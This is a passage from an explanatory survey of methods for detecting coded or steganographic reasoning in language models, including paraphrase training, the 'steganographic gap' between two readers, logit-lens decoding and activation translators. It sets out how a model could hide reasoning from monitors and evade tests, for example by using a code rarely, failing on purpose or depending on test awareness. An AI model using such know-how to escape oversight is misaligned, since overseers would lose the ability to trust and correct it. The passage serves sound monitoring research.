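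The two copies did almost equally well. When Roger repeated the training with four weaker base models, they all solved far fewer problems, but training on paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

This result would mean little if the models could have solved the problems without writing anything. To check, Roger trained one copy to answer with no reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the written reasoning was necessary, and its benefit didn't come merely from having more tokens to compute with.

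In a later comment, Roger estimated how much coded reasoning the test could have missed. He assumed that the paraphraser had broken at least a fifth of any code that depended on wording. In that case, the code could account for at most five times the measured difference between the copies, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so most of that gain must have come from plain language. He would be very concerned if a future model showed a difference of 5 points, because code could then account for as much as 25 points.

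The weak part of this argument is the one-fifth estimate, which Roger made by looking at the paraphrases. If the paraphraser had broken only a twentieth of the code, the same measurement would allow for 28 points. Another reason Roger calls the argument a rough sketch is that a small amount of plain reasoning might be enough for most of the 50-point gain. Accuracy would then be a poor measure of how much of the thinking was in plain language.

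According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has since used this method to look for encoded reasoning that a model might have learned during reinforcement learning. They cite the February 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, they wrote that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported any test meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

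### What can blur the result

If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, a code is only one possible reason. The paraphraser may have left out legitimate steps or written in a style that is harder for the base model to learn.

Roger's published examples show how easily a paraphrase can change the meaning of a text. In one, Claude correctly calculated the cosecant of 330 degrees as −2, then wrote, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase changed this to "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation," turning a doubt into a claim that the correct answer was wrong. Training on thousands of such texts could make a model perform worse for reasons unrelated to a code. The copies did equally well, so such errors can't have mattered much here, but they could matter in a test that finds a difference.

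In one variation, Roger cut the reasoning into chunks and had the paraphraser reword each chunk separately, which made the style less consistent. The copy trained on these texts did slightly worse. Inconsistent rewording is more likely to break a code, so the drop could be a faint sign of one. But Roger also kept paraphrases that were much too long or too short, which he had removed in the main test, and that could also explain the drop.

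In another variation, Roger deleted words at random. Deleting 5% lowered performance slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. He considers this result ambiguous, because base models have difficulty imitating badly damaged text. But deletion hurt the paraphrases about as much as the originals. If it had mainly been destroying a code that paraphrasing also destroys, it should have hurt the originals more.

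Finding no difference is just as hard to interpret. Some hidden content survives paraphrase because a code can depend on what a text mentions rather than its wording, like the order of the fruit in the salad recipe.

A paraphraser can also replace one code with another. If it turns every numbered list into a bulleted list and every bulleted list into plain sentences, the original signal is replaced by a new one that works just as well, and the copy trained on paraphrases can learn it. A commenter raised this objection, and Roger agreed that it was unclear how close his paraphrases came to such a one-for-one swap. He thought the standardised style and the random choices must have broken much of any such link.

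Anwar and colleagues point out that the copy trained on originals might fail to learn the code. Claude could have developed it over long reinforcement learning, and 10,000 examples may be too few to teach it from scratch. Neither copy would then have learned the code, so both would do equally well even though Claude relied on it.

Roger mentions that a code might help a model discover good solutions during reinforcement learning, and that the plain part of its reasoning may then be enough to teach another model the same skill. The test would then show no difference, even though the code had been useful. But it would also show that a model can reach high performance without the code, which is somewhat reassuring.

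The choice of task also limits the result. Another commenter doubted that Claude had any reason to hide its reasoning about mathematics. Roger replied that he was testing a different idea, that English is so wasteful that even mild pressure to be brief would make a model use something denser. He thinks the experiment mostly rules this out, although every run had a fairly generous length limit. The same commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company, might recognise Claude 3.7's code and preserve it. Roger would find that very surprising, but agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying. He had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was very hard to get it to paraphrase long texts.

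### Two readers of the same text

Anwar and colleagues give the same text to two readers and measure how much it helps each one. They don't use paraphrasing or train on the results.

The method starts from the premise that people hide messages for a purpose. If Bob receives a letter about the weather and walks to the one unlocked door, while a cellmate who has read the same letter stays where he is, Bob probably learned more from it than the weather. The warden can work this out without decoding the letter. Because the method doesn't depend on how normal the letter looks, it can in principle expose even a message that no comparison with innocent letters could detect.

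Anwar and colleagues name two readers. The receiver may know the code, while the sentinel is a trusted model that is about as capable but doesn't know it. In a test of whether a model reasons in code, the receiver is the model itself, reading its own earlier reasoning.

To compare the readers, they use the idea of usable information, adapted from work by Xu and others. Encrypting a note doesn't remove information from it in the usual mathematical sense, since anyone with the key can recover the note. But without the key the encrypted note is useless, just as a note in French is useless to someone who reads only English. Usable information therefore depends on the reader, and processing the text can increase it. For example, translating the French note adds nothing to what it says but makes it useful to the English reader.

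The auditor first chooses a question with a known answer and a way of scoring replies, such as the share that are right. The usable information in a text is the improvement that it brings to a reader's score:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

Here U is the best average score that the reader can achieve. The auditor calculates I separately for the receiver and the sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

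gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

The auditor subtracts each reader's score without the text from its score with the text, to avoid mistaking general ability for knowledge of a code. Suppose the receiver gets 70% of answers right without the text and 90% with it, while the sentinel improves from 50% to 70%. The receiver scores higher both times, but the text raises both readers' scores by 20 percentage points, so the gap between their gains is zero.

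A gap of 10 points means something different when the text helps the receiver by 12 points than when it helps by 60. Anwar and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the receiver's improvement:

normalised gap = [I(receiver) − I(sentinel)] / I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

When the gap is positive, this fraction is the share of the text's usefulness to the receiver that the sentinel can't use. It is 0 if the text helps both equally, 1 if it helps only the receiver, and negative if it helps the sentinel more. The fraction is meaningless if the text doesn't help the receiver at all, so the test needs a task where the reasoning makes a difference.

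The suspected model writes its reasoning for a set of problems. Both readers then answer the auditor's question twice, once with that reasoning and once without it. In most of the experiments, the readers had to answer without writing any reasoning first, because a reader that solved the problem from scratch wouldn't need the text. The researchers usually collected five pieces of reasoning for each problem and ten answers for each piece, to reduce the effect of chance. If a text made a reader do worse, they counted its usable information as zero, because a reader can always ignore a text.

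### Testing the measure on known codes

Anwar and colleagues considered current models too poor at hiding their reasoning to provide natural examples, so they created their own codes. Their experiments test whether the measure responds properly to a known code, but leave open whether any released model uses one.

The simplest experiment used puzzles in which a model has to keep track of a coin through up to eight flips. The researchers trained three versions of a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. One had no restrictions on its reasoning. The other two lost reward whenever they wrote "heads" or "tails", and were instructed to use code words instead. One used *Sun* for heads and *Moon* for tails. The other could also write *East* for heads and *West* for tails, and it earned a bonus for using a variety of code words, because without the bonus it settled on one for each side.

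The researchers then had the versions read each other's reasoning. When the version with four code words read its own, its accuracy rose by 52 percentage points. The version with only *Sun* and *Moon* read the same text and improved by 37 points. The gap is 15 points, which gives a normalised gap of 15 / 52, or about 0.29, meaning that the partly informed reader missed a little under a third of the accuracy gain.

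| Code words in the reasoning | Code words the sentinel knew | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | all four | about 0 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | none | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | none | 0.70 |
| none | none | 0.01 |

A gap of 0.92 means the reasoning raised accuracy by 52 points for the reader who knew the code but by only about 4 points for the reader who didn't.

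Counting unfamiliar words also doesn't predict the gap. In the table's second and fourth rows, the sentinel faced two code words it didn't know, but the gap was 0.29 in one case and 0.70 in the other. A reader who already knows that *Sun* means heads can follow some of the steps and may be able to guess from them what *East* means, while a reader who knows none of the words has no such steps to work from.

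A positive gap doesn't show that the model used the code to think, because using it to send messages would also produce a gap. Distinguishing these uses still requires a corruption test like the one Schulz and colleagues ran.

Another experiment varied the strength of the code. A larger Qwen model reasoned about school mathematics, harder questions from several subjects, and the coin puzzles. The researchers gave it back its own reasoning unchanged, but in the sentinel's copy they disguised a random share of the words with Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the sentinel was the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them, so the measure can register a partial code as well as a complete one.

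### Helping the second reader

A sentinel that learns to read the code should close the gap. Anwar and colleagues tested this by having the sentinel reason for longer about the *Sun* and *Moon* reasoning. They instructed it to decode any code words and not to solve the puzzle from scratch. They then added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it going until it reached a set number of tokens. The gap shrank as the sentinel reasoned for longer. Its output also included the meanings of *Sun* and *Moon* more often, so the improvement came at least partly from decoding.

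The researchers also trained a paraphraser to help the sentinel. Ordinary paraphrasing can close the gap either by making the text clearer to the sentinel or by spoiling it for the receiver, as the censor did by writing "deceased". An auditor who wants to know what the message meant needs the clearer text, so the researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for narrowing the gap and penalised it whenever its rewording changed the receiver's answer. This worked on the reasoning with four code words, even though the sentinel had no key to any of them.

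The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap. The sentinel got far more from the reworded text than from the original, while the receiver got as much from one as from the other. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for narrowing the gap, helped the sentinel much less. The first had in effect learned to translate without being given a dictionary, but it needed many puzzles with known answers and a receiver that would reveal what it got from the text.

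The last experiment used a code that anyone could read. A model had to summarise loan applications and then decide on each one from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded. The researchers trained the model to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It then made the expected decision about 90% of the time. Deciding only by whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses would have produced the expected decision 70% of the time.

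The summary's tone carried information that its words did not state. The trained model and its untrained base version each predicted the loan decision correctly from the summary 88% of the time. The base model gained about twice as much from reading it as the trained model did, so the normalised gap was −1. Most capable models can tell a gloomy summary from a cheerful one, so by this measure the tone isn't steganographic.

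The researchers also asked both models for the applicant's nationality. The gap was again exactly zero, but this time because the summary helped neither model answer. This is odd, because the trained model had learned to vary the summary's tone by nationality, and someone who knew that gloomy summaries meant English applicants could have used the tone to answer. The model could evidently write in this way without being able to answer a direct question about it, much as o3 uses words that it can't explain. An auditor can therefore measure a gap of zero because the receiving model fails to apply what it learned in training when it answers.

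Anwar and colleagues borrowed this set-up from Farquhar and others, whose model also used tone at first. After much more training, that model switched to a private code, which did produce a positive gap.

### Choosing the second reader

The test works properly only if the sentinel is as able as the receiver in every respect except knowledge of the code. Otherwise the gap between them may reflect a difference in ability.

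Anwar and colleagues prove that one reader can gain more than another from a message that contains no code. In their example, a computer picks 0 or 1 at random, adds some random noise, and gives both readers the result. One reader guesses 1 whenever the result is above one half and is right 69% of the time. The other is too simple to use the result and always guesses 1, so it is right 50% of the time. Neither could beat 50% without the result, so the gap between their gains is 19 percentage points. A difficult proof could also produce a gap if only one reader understood the mathematics.

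A weak sentinel can also cause the test to miss a code. In the Rot13 experiment, the researchers tried a smaller Qwen model as the sentinel. When few words were in cipher, the gap was negative, because the smaller model was worse at the problems on its own and could gain more from any help.

A more powerful sentinel isn't always better either. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, so that *th* becomes *gx*, for instance. The model had to write a program with a hidden fault that only a secret input would trigger. The auditor wanted to know the secret input, and the researchers left out any reasoning that stated it openly. They used four OpenAI models as sentinels and varied how many examples GPT-4.1 learned the cipher from.

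| Sentinel | 2,000 examples | 4,000 examples | 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The normalised gap mostly grew with training, as one would expect from a model getting better at the cipher. But GPT-5 recovered much less than the older GPT-4.1, and nothing at the end. When the researchers read GPT-5's answers, they saw that it often returned an empty reply to text in cipher, possibly because its safety training discourages it from handling disguised text. Its gap of 1.00 may therefore reflect its unwillingness to answer more than the strength of the cipher. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage, because the researchers had made the receiver from it, and related models may find each other's ciphers easier to read.

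The gap is defined by the best score each reader can achieve, but researchers can only measure the scores they manage to elicit. They will see a code where there is none if they underestimate the sentinel, and may miss one if they underestimate the receiver. Giving the models more attempts or extra training would reduce both errors. A receiver that knows about the test could also make the gap disappear by failing on purpose, as if its own reasoning didn't help it.

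A suitable sentinel may be hard to find for the most capable models. An older or smaller model is easier to trust, but it may not follow the subject matter well enough to avoid false alarms. Another copy of the same model is equally capable, but it also knows the code, so the gap would be zero. The version from before reinforcement learning is a natural compromise, and it worked well enough in the loan experiment. After long training on difficult problems, though, the final model will have learned much besides any code, and some of the gap will come from that other learning.

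### Choosing the question

Anwar and colleagues' measure depends just as much on what the auditor asks. They encoded mathematical reasoning with Rot13, which changes letters but not numerals, and inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts. When they asked for the answer to the mathematics problem, the gap stayed near zero because the sentinel could get the answer from the numerals. But when they asked whether the text mentioned being tested, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more of the words. An auditor who had asked only about the mathematics would have concluded that the text hid nothing.

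The main Rot13 experiment avoided this problem by having the model write all its numbers as words first. Without that step, the normalised gap on the mathematics-heavy questions never exceeded about 0.15, even when every word was in cipher. A person would have found those texts almost unreadable, but the sentinel needed very little of the text.

Some hidden content should not trigger the test. For example, a company might hide an identifier in its model's writing so it can later recognise the text as its own. The identifier helps nobody solve a problem, so it produces no gap, but a detector that looks for any hidden pattern might flag it.

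Other omissions are more serious. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, a sender can hide something that only a question outside the list would reveal. To escape detection, the hidden content must be irrelevant to every question on the list, so adding questions never makes hiding easier and usually makes it harder. An auditor who can name the main dangers, such as copying files out of the company or disabling a monitor, can therefore make the test much harder to evade by asking about each one.

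Even the right question can fail to reveal a code if the test leaves out part of the situation. Suppose a hidden message tells an agent either to obey a traffic light or to do the opposite, and the light is equally likely to be red or green. Someone who decodes the message but can't see the light still can't tell whether the agent will go. In a test without the light, the message therefore helps neither the agent nor the sentinel, and the gap between them is zero. When both can see the light, the message tells the agent what to do, but the sentinel still can't read it. Anwar and colleagues prove this formally and suggest that a model's awareness of being tested could have the same effect as the light. For agents that browse the web, auditors may be unable to reproduce everything the agent would see.

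The test also misses effects that come later. The invoice agent's reasoning might contain a coded reminder that matters only at the end of the financial year, when the agent may still have its notes. The reminder won't help anyone with today's invoices, so an auditor who scores only today's work will find no gap.

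## Can coded reasoning be read from a model's internal activity?

Rewording a text or giving it to a second reader can show that it carries hidden information, but usually not what that information is. The model's internal activity may reveal more. If the invoice agent writes *loaf* to mean a transfer and then acts on its plan, something inside it must connect the word with transfers, and an analyst with access to the model's internals can look for that connection.

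For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, that every layer updates. After the last layer, the model compares this list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the more likely it is to write that token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies the same comparison to the list from a middle layer. It shows which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped there.

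Suppose each list had two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. The stored list is (2, 0) for "loaf" and (0, 2) for "transfer", and a word's score is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the agent's list is (1, 3) at a middle layer, "loaf" scores 2 and "transfer" scores 6. If later layers change the list to (4, 1), "loaf" scores 8 and "transfer" scores 2. The agent then writes "loaf", even though the lens shows "transfer" at the middle layer.

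*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out two weaknesses. The lens assumes that middle layers store information in the format the top layer uses, which they may not. It also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

### Reading a cipher without the key

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested the lens on a model that reasoned in cipher. They collected a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses to ordinary user requests, encoded the reasoning in Rot13 and left the answers in English. They trained the model on 85,500 of these examples.

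They tested it on 50 questions that each required several steps. One asked for the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly, and its deciphered reasoning usually included the right person and state.

In the middle and later layers, the lens often showed the English for the word the model was about to finish writing in cipher. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. To turn these readings into readable text without the key, Fang and Marks took the lens's top word at each token and dropped repeats. They gave the fragments to a small language model, told it that the transcript was corrupted, and asked it to reconstruct the original. For example, the small model correctly recovered a remark about Sally Ride from the fragments "first American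 woman space hearing about Ride right".

A larger model then compared each reconstruction with the deciphered reasoning and rated the similarity from 0 to 10. Layer 58 gave much better results than layer 40. Averaging several layers hardly helped, but keeping only words with high lens scores improved the ratings considerably. Fang and Marks describe the final accuracy as substantial. But the rating measures overall similarity, so a reconstruction could score well and still get an important name wrong.

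The published examples contain such errors. For a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the model's reasoning named only Hillary Clinton, who served under Barack Obama. The lens also produced the fragment "Cond" several times, and the small model turned this into a claim that Condoleezza Rice held the office under George W. Bush. Rice did hold it until January 2009, so the larger model may have represented her as an alternative, but it never concluded that she was the answer. In the Sally Ride example, the reconstruction included her correct birth year, 1951, which wasn't in the reasoning, so the small model must have supplied it. It also gave her birthplace as Sacramento, a claim that wasn't in the reasoning.

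Fang and Marks also tried probes, which search a model's activations for one chosen concept. They recorded the activations for the plain words "Sally Ride", subtracted those for random words, and looked for places in the enciphered reasoning where the activations were similar. The similarity peaked where the reasoning was about her. A probe can't translate an unknown text, but it could help a monitor check for something specified in advance, such as the model's plan to disable its oversight.

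### Compared with questioning a speaker

A linguist working with a native speaker can ask what *grollet* means, suggest a translation and have the speaker correct it. An analyst using the logit lens instead reads English words from the model's internal activity before it produces each word. This doesn't depend on the model's honesty or ability to explain, which is useful with a model like o3 that can't define its own vocabulary. But some of the English words are stray associations, and the analyst can't ask the model which ones it meant.

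Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An analyst could ask one what the agent was thinking of when it wrote *loaf*. The answer would be the oracle's interpretation rather than the agent's own account, and oracles are not very reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that they don't indicate how certain they are. When Jakkli and others tested some on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

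### Words that drifted during training

Rot13 is an unusually easy case. Each enciphered word corresponds to one English word, and the training examples were enciphered versions of the model's own English reasoning. The training also adjusted the model in only a limited way. The model may have kept reasoning in English and learned to encipher the result in its last layers, in which case the lens showed the words before they were enciphered. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a code that develops during reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly.

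Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that there is no upper limit on how far such a vocabulary can drift from human writing when training rewards only the final answer. They measured drift as the relative entropy between human writing and the model's. The model can change every word of its reasoning without losing reward as long as its answers stay right. Training on fixed examples limits the drift because the model has to keep matching them.

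The proof shows what reinforcement learning allows, not what it usually does. In the experiments, when a task required behaviour that the original model didn't already have, models drifted further under reinforcement learning than when they imitated examples. One small model wrote about the cost of a dog when the arithmetic problem was about the cost of grooming it. Separate runs from the same starting model and data also produced different habits, so a dictionary compiled for one model might be useless for another trained the same way.

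The tools may need retraining too. *Believe it or Not* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to conceal its use of hints. Analysis tools built for the original model detected that the trained model's internal activity had changed, but couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format. The change specific to the hint was about a tenth the size of the total change.

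There is better evidence that the lens can work when the text contains no trace of the reasoning and nobody has trained the model to encipher anything. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open models questions followed by filler tokens, such as a row of dots. For one question, the models had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They had to answer without writing any reasoning, and on most tasks they did better with the filler.

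The researchers applied the lens at every dot, in the upper half of the layers. They subtracted the average reading across questions to remove words that always appear, then added up what was left. The hidden intermediate results, here 74 and 6, were the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When a Claude model picked the likeliest of the top 50 candidates, the figure rose to between 82% and 94%. These rates cover only questions that the models answered correctly.

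Some of that improvement may come from guesswork. On sums like the tungsten one, Claude identified both numbers 82% of the time for DeepSeek V3. When the researchers replaced the two numbers in the list with random ones, Claude still got both right 39% of the time, probably because the list also contained the names of elements. Guesswork can't explain the results on equations with random numbers and meaningless variable names, where the hidden value was among DeepSeek V3's top two candidates 82% of the time without Claude's help.

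Brauer and colleagues also checked that the model used the information they had read. They took the internal record the model had stored at the dots for one question and inserted it while the model was answering another. On average, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

### Meanings without a word

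The logit lens can only produce tokens from the model's vocabulary. If a model had a concept like the Calcutta thieves' word for swallowing a stolen object to avoid detection, the lens might show "swallow", "stolen" and "hide", and a reader would have to infer the concept from them. For this reason, Brauer and colleagues expect goals and deceptive intentions to be harder to recover than numbers and cities, though not necessarily impossible.

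Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a refinement called the Jacobian lens. It corrects for differences in format between layers by estimating how a change at each layer would affect the model's current and later words, averaged over a thousand texts. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed "secretly" and "trick", which would be enough to alert a monitor but not to identify the trick. The lens still identifies mainly single-token concepts, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

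Some information can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in the lens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested directions that make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. One direction made a Llama model name the capitals of countries with 88% accuracy, while the lens scored only 5.6%. The study found 14 such task-model combinations, and a lens with an added correction for each layer failed on 13 of them. Failing to find coded reasoning with a lens is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

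### Translating activations into sentences

A method that writes whole sentences could describe a concept that has no single word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

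The pair could in principle develop its own code, since the reward doesn't require the description to mean what it appears to mean. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

But the descriptions contain many false statements. Researchers can count the ones about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 with new results for a small Qwen model. Training normally begins with another model's guesses about what each activation represents, but in one version the experimenters asked that model for false guesses instead.

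| Model and starting guesses | Variation in activations reconstructed | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 61% | 64% about themes, 28% about named things, 24% about details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal | 70% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

Different models judged the Claude and Qwen claims, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. The two Qwen rows are the most troubling because they show that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. A system that almost never made a plausible claim reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the normal one. Even false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction.

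Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. This advice helps less with a code, because the analyst wants the specific claim, such as that *loaf* means a transfer.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a reward for statements that a judge could verify. They used this reward only briefly at the end of training, because using it throughout made the descriptions vague and evasive. The judge could check statements about the visible text, but nobody can check statements about hidden thoughts this way. Longer training also made the descriptions less informative on some tests, even as the reconstructions improved.

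A translator may also copy or guess from the nearby text instead of using the model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. A good guesser could get the word from the hints, but the translator's descriptions mentioned it most often at the start of the model's reply, when the model had given few hints or none. This suggests that the descriptions were based on the activations.

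### Checking a translation without an answer key

Fang and Marks could score their reconstructions because anyone can reverse Rot13. A vocabulary that drifted during training has no correct translation to compare with, and a fluent reading may be the translator's invention. As with the doll letters, an analyst needs evidence other than the reading itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such evidence when they studied why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it had classified the user as a Russian speaker, despite the English question, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

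The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. After the first line of a rhyme, the description of Opus 4.6's activations included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then used the "mouse" rhyme instead about half the time.

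An analyst could test a reading of the invoice agent's *loaf* the same way. If the reading is "transfer", the analyst could change it to "refund" and see whether the agent starts issuing refunds. If it does, the reading has probably captured something the agent acts on. If it doesn't, the reading may be wrong, or the analyst may have edited the wrong layer, as may have happened with the rhymes that didn't change.

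## Which detection limits apply to model reasoning?

Steganalysis theory describes two prisoners who share a secret and a warden who sees only their letters. A reasoning model writes to itself, and its owner has a complete copy of the model and can run it repeatedly on the same prompt. These differences mostly make a code easier to detect than the theory suggests. But a monitor, unlike the warden, doesn't know what innocent writing looks like.

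### No sample of innocent reasoning

Cachin's bound compares coded letters with innocent ones. But nobody has a collection of traces (individual chains of thought) known to be free of code, and identifying such traces would require the detector that is missing.

The obvious substitutes for a sample of a model's innocent reasoning all differ from it for harmless reasons. Human writing contains less of the shorthand that models use. The same model before reinforcement learning hadn't yet learned to solve hard problems, so it would write differently from the trained model even if the trained model never developed a code. Another company's model has its own habits. For example, o3 uses the word "marinade", while DeepSeek writes "Dg" for "Dog".

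The owner can also calculate the exact probability that the model gives to every token, which nobody could do for Alice's letters. But if the model picked up a code in training, those probabilities already include it, so comparing the model's traces with them would show no difference, whether or not the traces were coded. Unlike Alice, who can also write innocently, the model may have no separate, uncoded way of writing to compare against.

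### The owner has the key

The proof that hidden messages can escape every efficient detector assumes that the warden, who inspects the messages, doesn't have the key. A model that writes to itself has no one else to agree on a key with. Whatever it uses to read its code must be in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in the text it is processing. The owner has both, so the proof doesn't apply when the owner is the warden.

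A model's owner can't look up *loaf* in the weights as if they were a codebook, but can use a copy of the model to read the code. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives the copy the prompt and the reasoning, lets it produce outputs, and has a separate judge examine them. The monitor doesn't have to ask the copy what the words mean. For the invoice agent, the copy would read the sentence about the loaf and the toaster and then split a transfer in a simulated payment system, and the judge would need to understand only the transfer.

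This avoids the problem that o3 couldn't explain its own vocabulary. Anwar and colleagues say it also explains why Stickland and Korbak had earlier found that a model trained to write steganographic reasoning was best monitored by itself. The method would still fail if the copy behaved differently in the simulation, or if the plan depended on something the simulation left out.

### Hidden reasoning has to be useful

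Alice can hide anything in a letter to Bob, including a telephone number he won't need for a year, but encoded reasoning has to help the model reach its answer. That is why corrupting the text or giving it to a second reader can expose the encoding.

The amount of hidden information also has to grow with the amount of reasoning. In the shell game with five cups, recording the ball's position takes about 2.3 bits per move, so ten moves take 23 bits and a thousand take 2,300. Suppose a model can hide at most ten moves in one page without being detected. To hide a thousand moves in a hundred pages, it would have to hide a hundred times as much information, but under the square root law the safe amount would grow only tenfold.

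If the law carried over to model reasoning, it would therefore help with the long tasks that matter most to the safety case. But it applies only to imperfect codes, and its proofs cover much simpler material than prose. Some dangerous content is also very short. A note to go ahead with a plan the model already has takes only one bit, while working out how to sabotage a project may take thousands.

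### Hiding well takes precise sampling

A sender who wants perfect security has to match the probabilities of innocent text exactly. Suppose a model would normally write "tea" 50% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "juice" 20%. It could write "tea" for a 0, and for a 1 it could write "coffee" 60% of the time and "juice" 40%. If zeros and ones are equally common, each word appears as often as before.

Programs that hide messages in a language model's text do this arithmetic outside the model, using its exact probabilities. A model that reasons in a secret code would have to adjust its own probabilities while working out the next step of the hidden calculation. The models that succeeded in Schulz and colleagues' experiments met a much lower standard, because their text only had to avoid looking suspicious to another model.

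The steps of a calculation also lack the apparent randomness of an encrypted message. If the first hidden value for a particular prompt is always 0, the model will write "tea" every time. The owner can run that prompt a hundred times and notice that a word that should vary never does. They can then change a number in the prompt that is unrelated to drinks and see whether the word changes.

This test partly makes up for the missing sample of innocent reasoning by comparing the model with itself. However, the tester has to guess what to change, and innocent wording can also depend on a prompt in unexpected ways. A model could defeat the test by scrambling its hidden values with something random, such as words it happened to write earlier, but that would add work at each step.

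Models' poor control over their reasoning text should make it harder for them to hide coded meaning there. OpenAI measured this weakness in March 2026, but newer results from AISI suggest it is fading, so it is not safe to assume that future models will have it.

### How evidence adds up

A code that is nearly invisible in one trace may be detectable in thousands. Suppose each coded trace differs from innocent ones by only 0.001 bits of relative entropy, and the traces are independent. The monitor has to decide whether a whole batch of *n* traces is coded, without ever accusing an innocent model. By Cachin's bound, its probability of missing the code is at least

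2^(−0.001*n*).

For this to fall to 1%, 0.001*n* must reach log₂ 100, or about 6.644. The monitor therefore needs at least 6,644 traces.

| Traces | Total relative entropy | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 bits | 99.93% |
| 100 | 0.1 bits | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 6,644 | 6.644 bits | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 0.1% |

A real detector would probably need more traces, but a company with millions of users would collect this many quickly. The company also knows that they all come from the same model, whereas an investigator looking for hidden messages online has to find a few guilty senders among many innocent ones.

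A monitor can combine evidence from many traces more easily when the model reuses its vocabulary. If Alice and Bob changed their code every morning, what the warden learned on Monday would be of little use on Tuesday. A model starts every conversation with the same weights, so unless it builds a new code from each prompt, *loaf* will mean the same thing in every trace. The monitor can then use early traces to learn which words to look for in later ones.

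Using the code rarely would make it much harder to detect. If only one trace in a hundred were coded, the relative entropy per trace would fall by a factor of about 10,000, for the same reason as in the square root law, and the monitor would need at least 66 million traces. Pooling traces also comes too late to stop a single harmful action, because the 99.93% in the first row applies to the trace in which the agent plans that action.

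Nobody can measure the 0.001 bits for a real model, because doing so requires knowing how its innocent traces are distributed. An imperfect estimate of that distribution can make innocent traces look coded. Suppose the monitor uses last month's traces as its reference, and users have since begun asking more questions about tax. If that change alone makes traces differ from the reference by 0.01 bits per trace, 6,644 innocent traces would produce about 66 bits of apparent evidence for a code, ten times as much as the real code in the example would produce.

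### How much the reasoning reveals

Steganalysis tests whether a text contains something hidden. A monitor usually needs to determine something narrower, such as whether the agent is about to cheat, and it can do this without a sample of innocent reasoning. Anwar and colleagues calculate how much the reasoning can help the monitor. Their work first appeared in February 2026 and is separate from the work on the steganographic gap, which also has Anwar as first author.

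They use mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *I* be the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer to the monitor's question, for someone who has already seen the prompt. They prove that

gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning ≤ √(2*I*).

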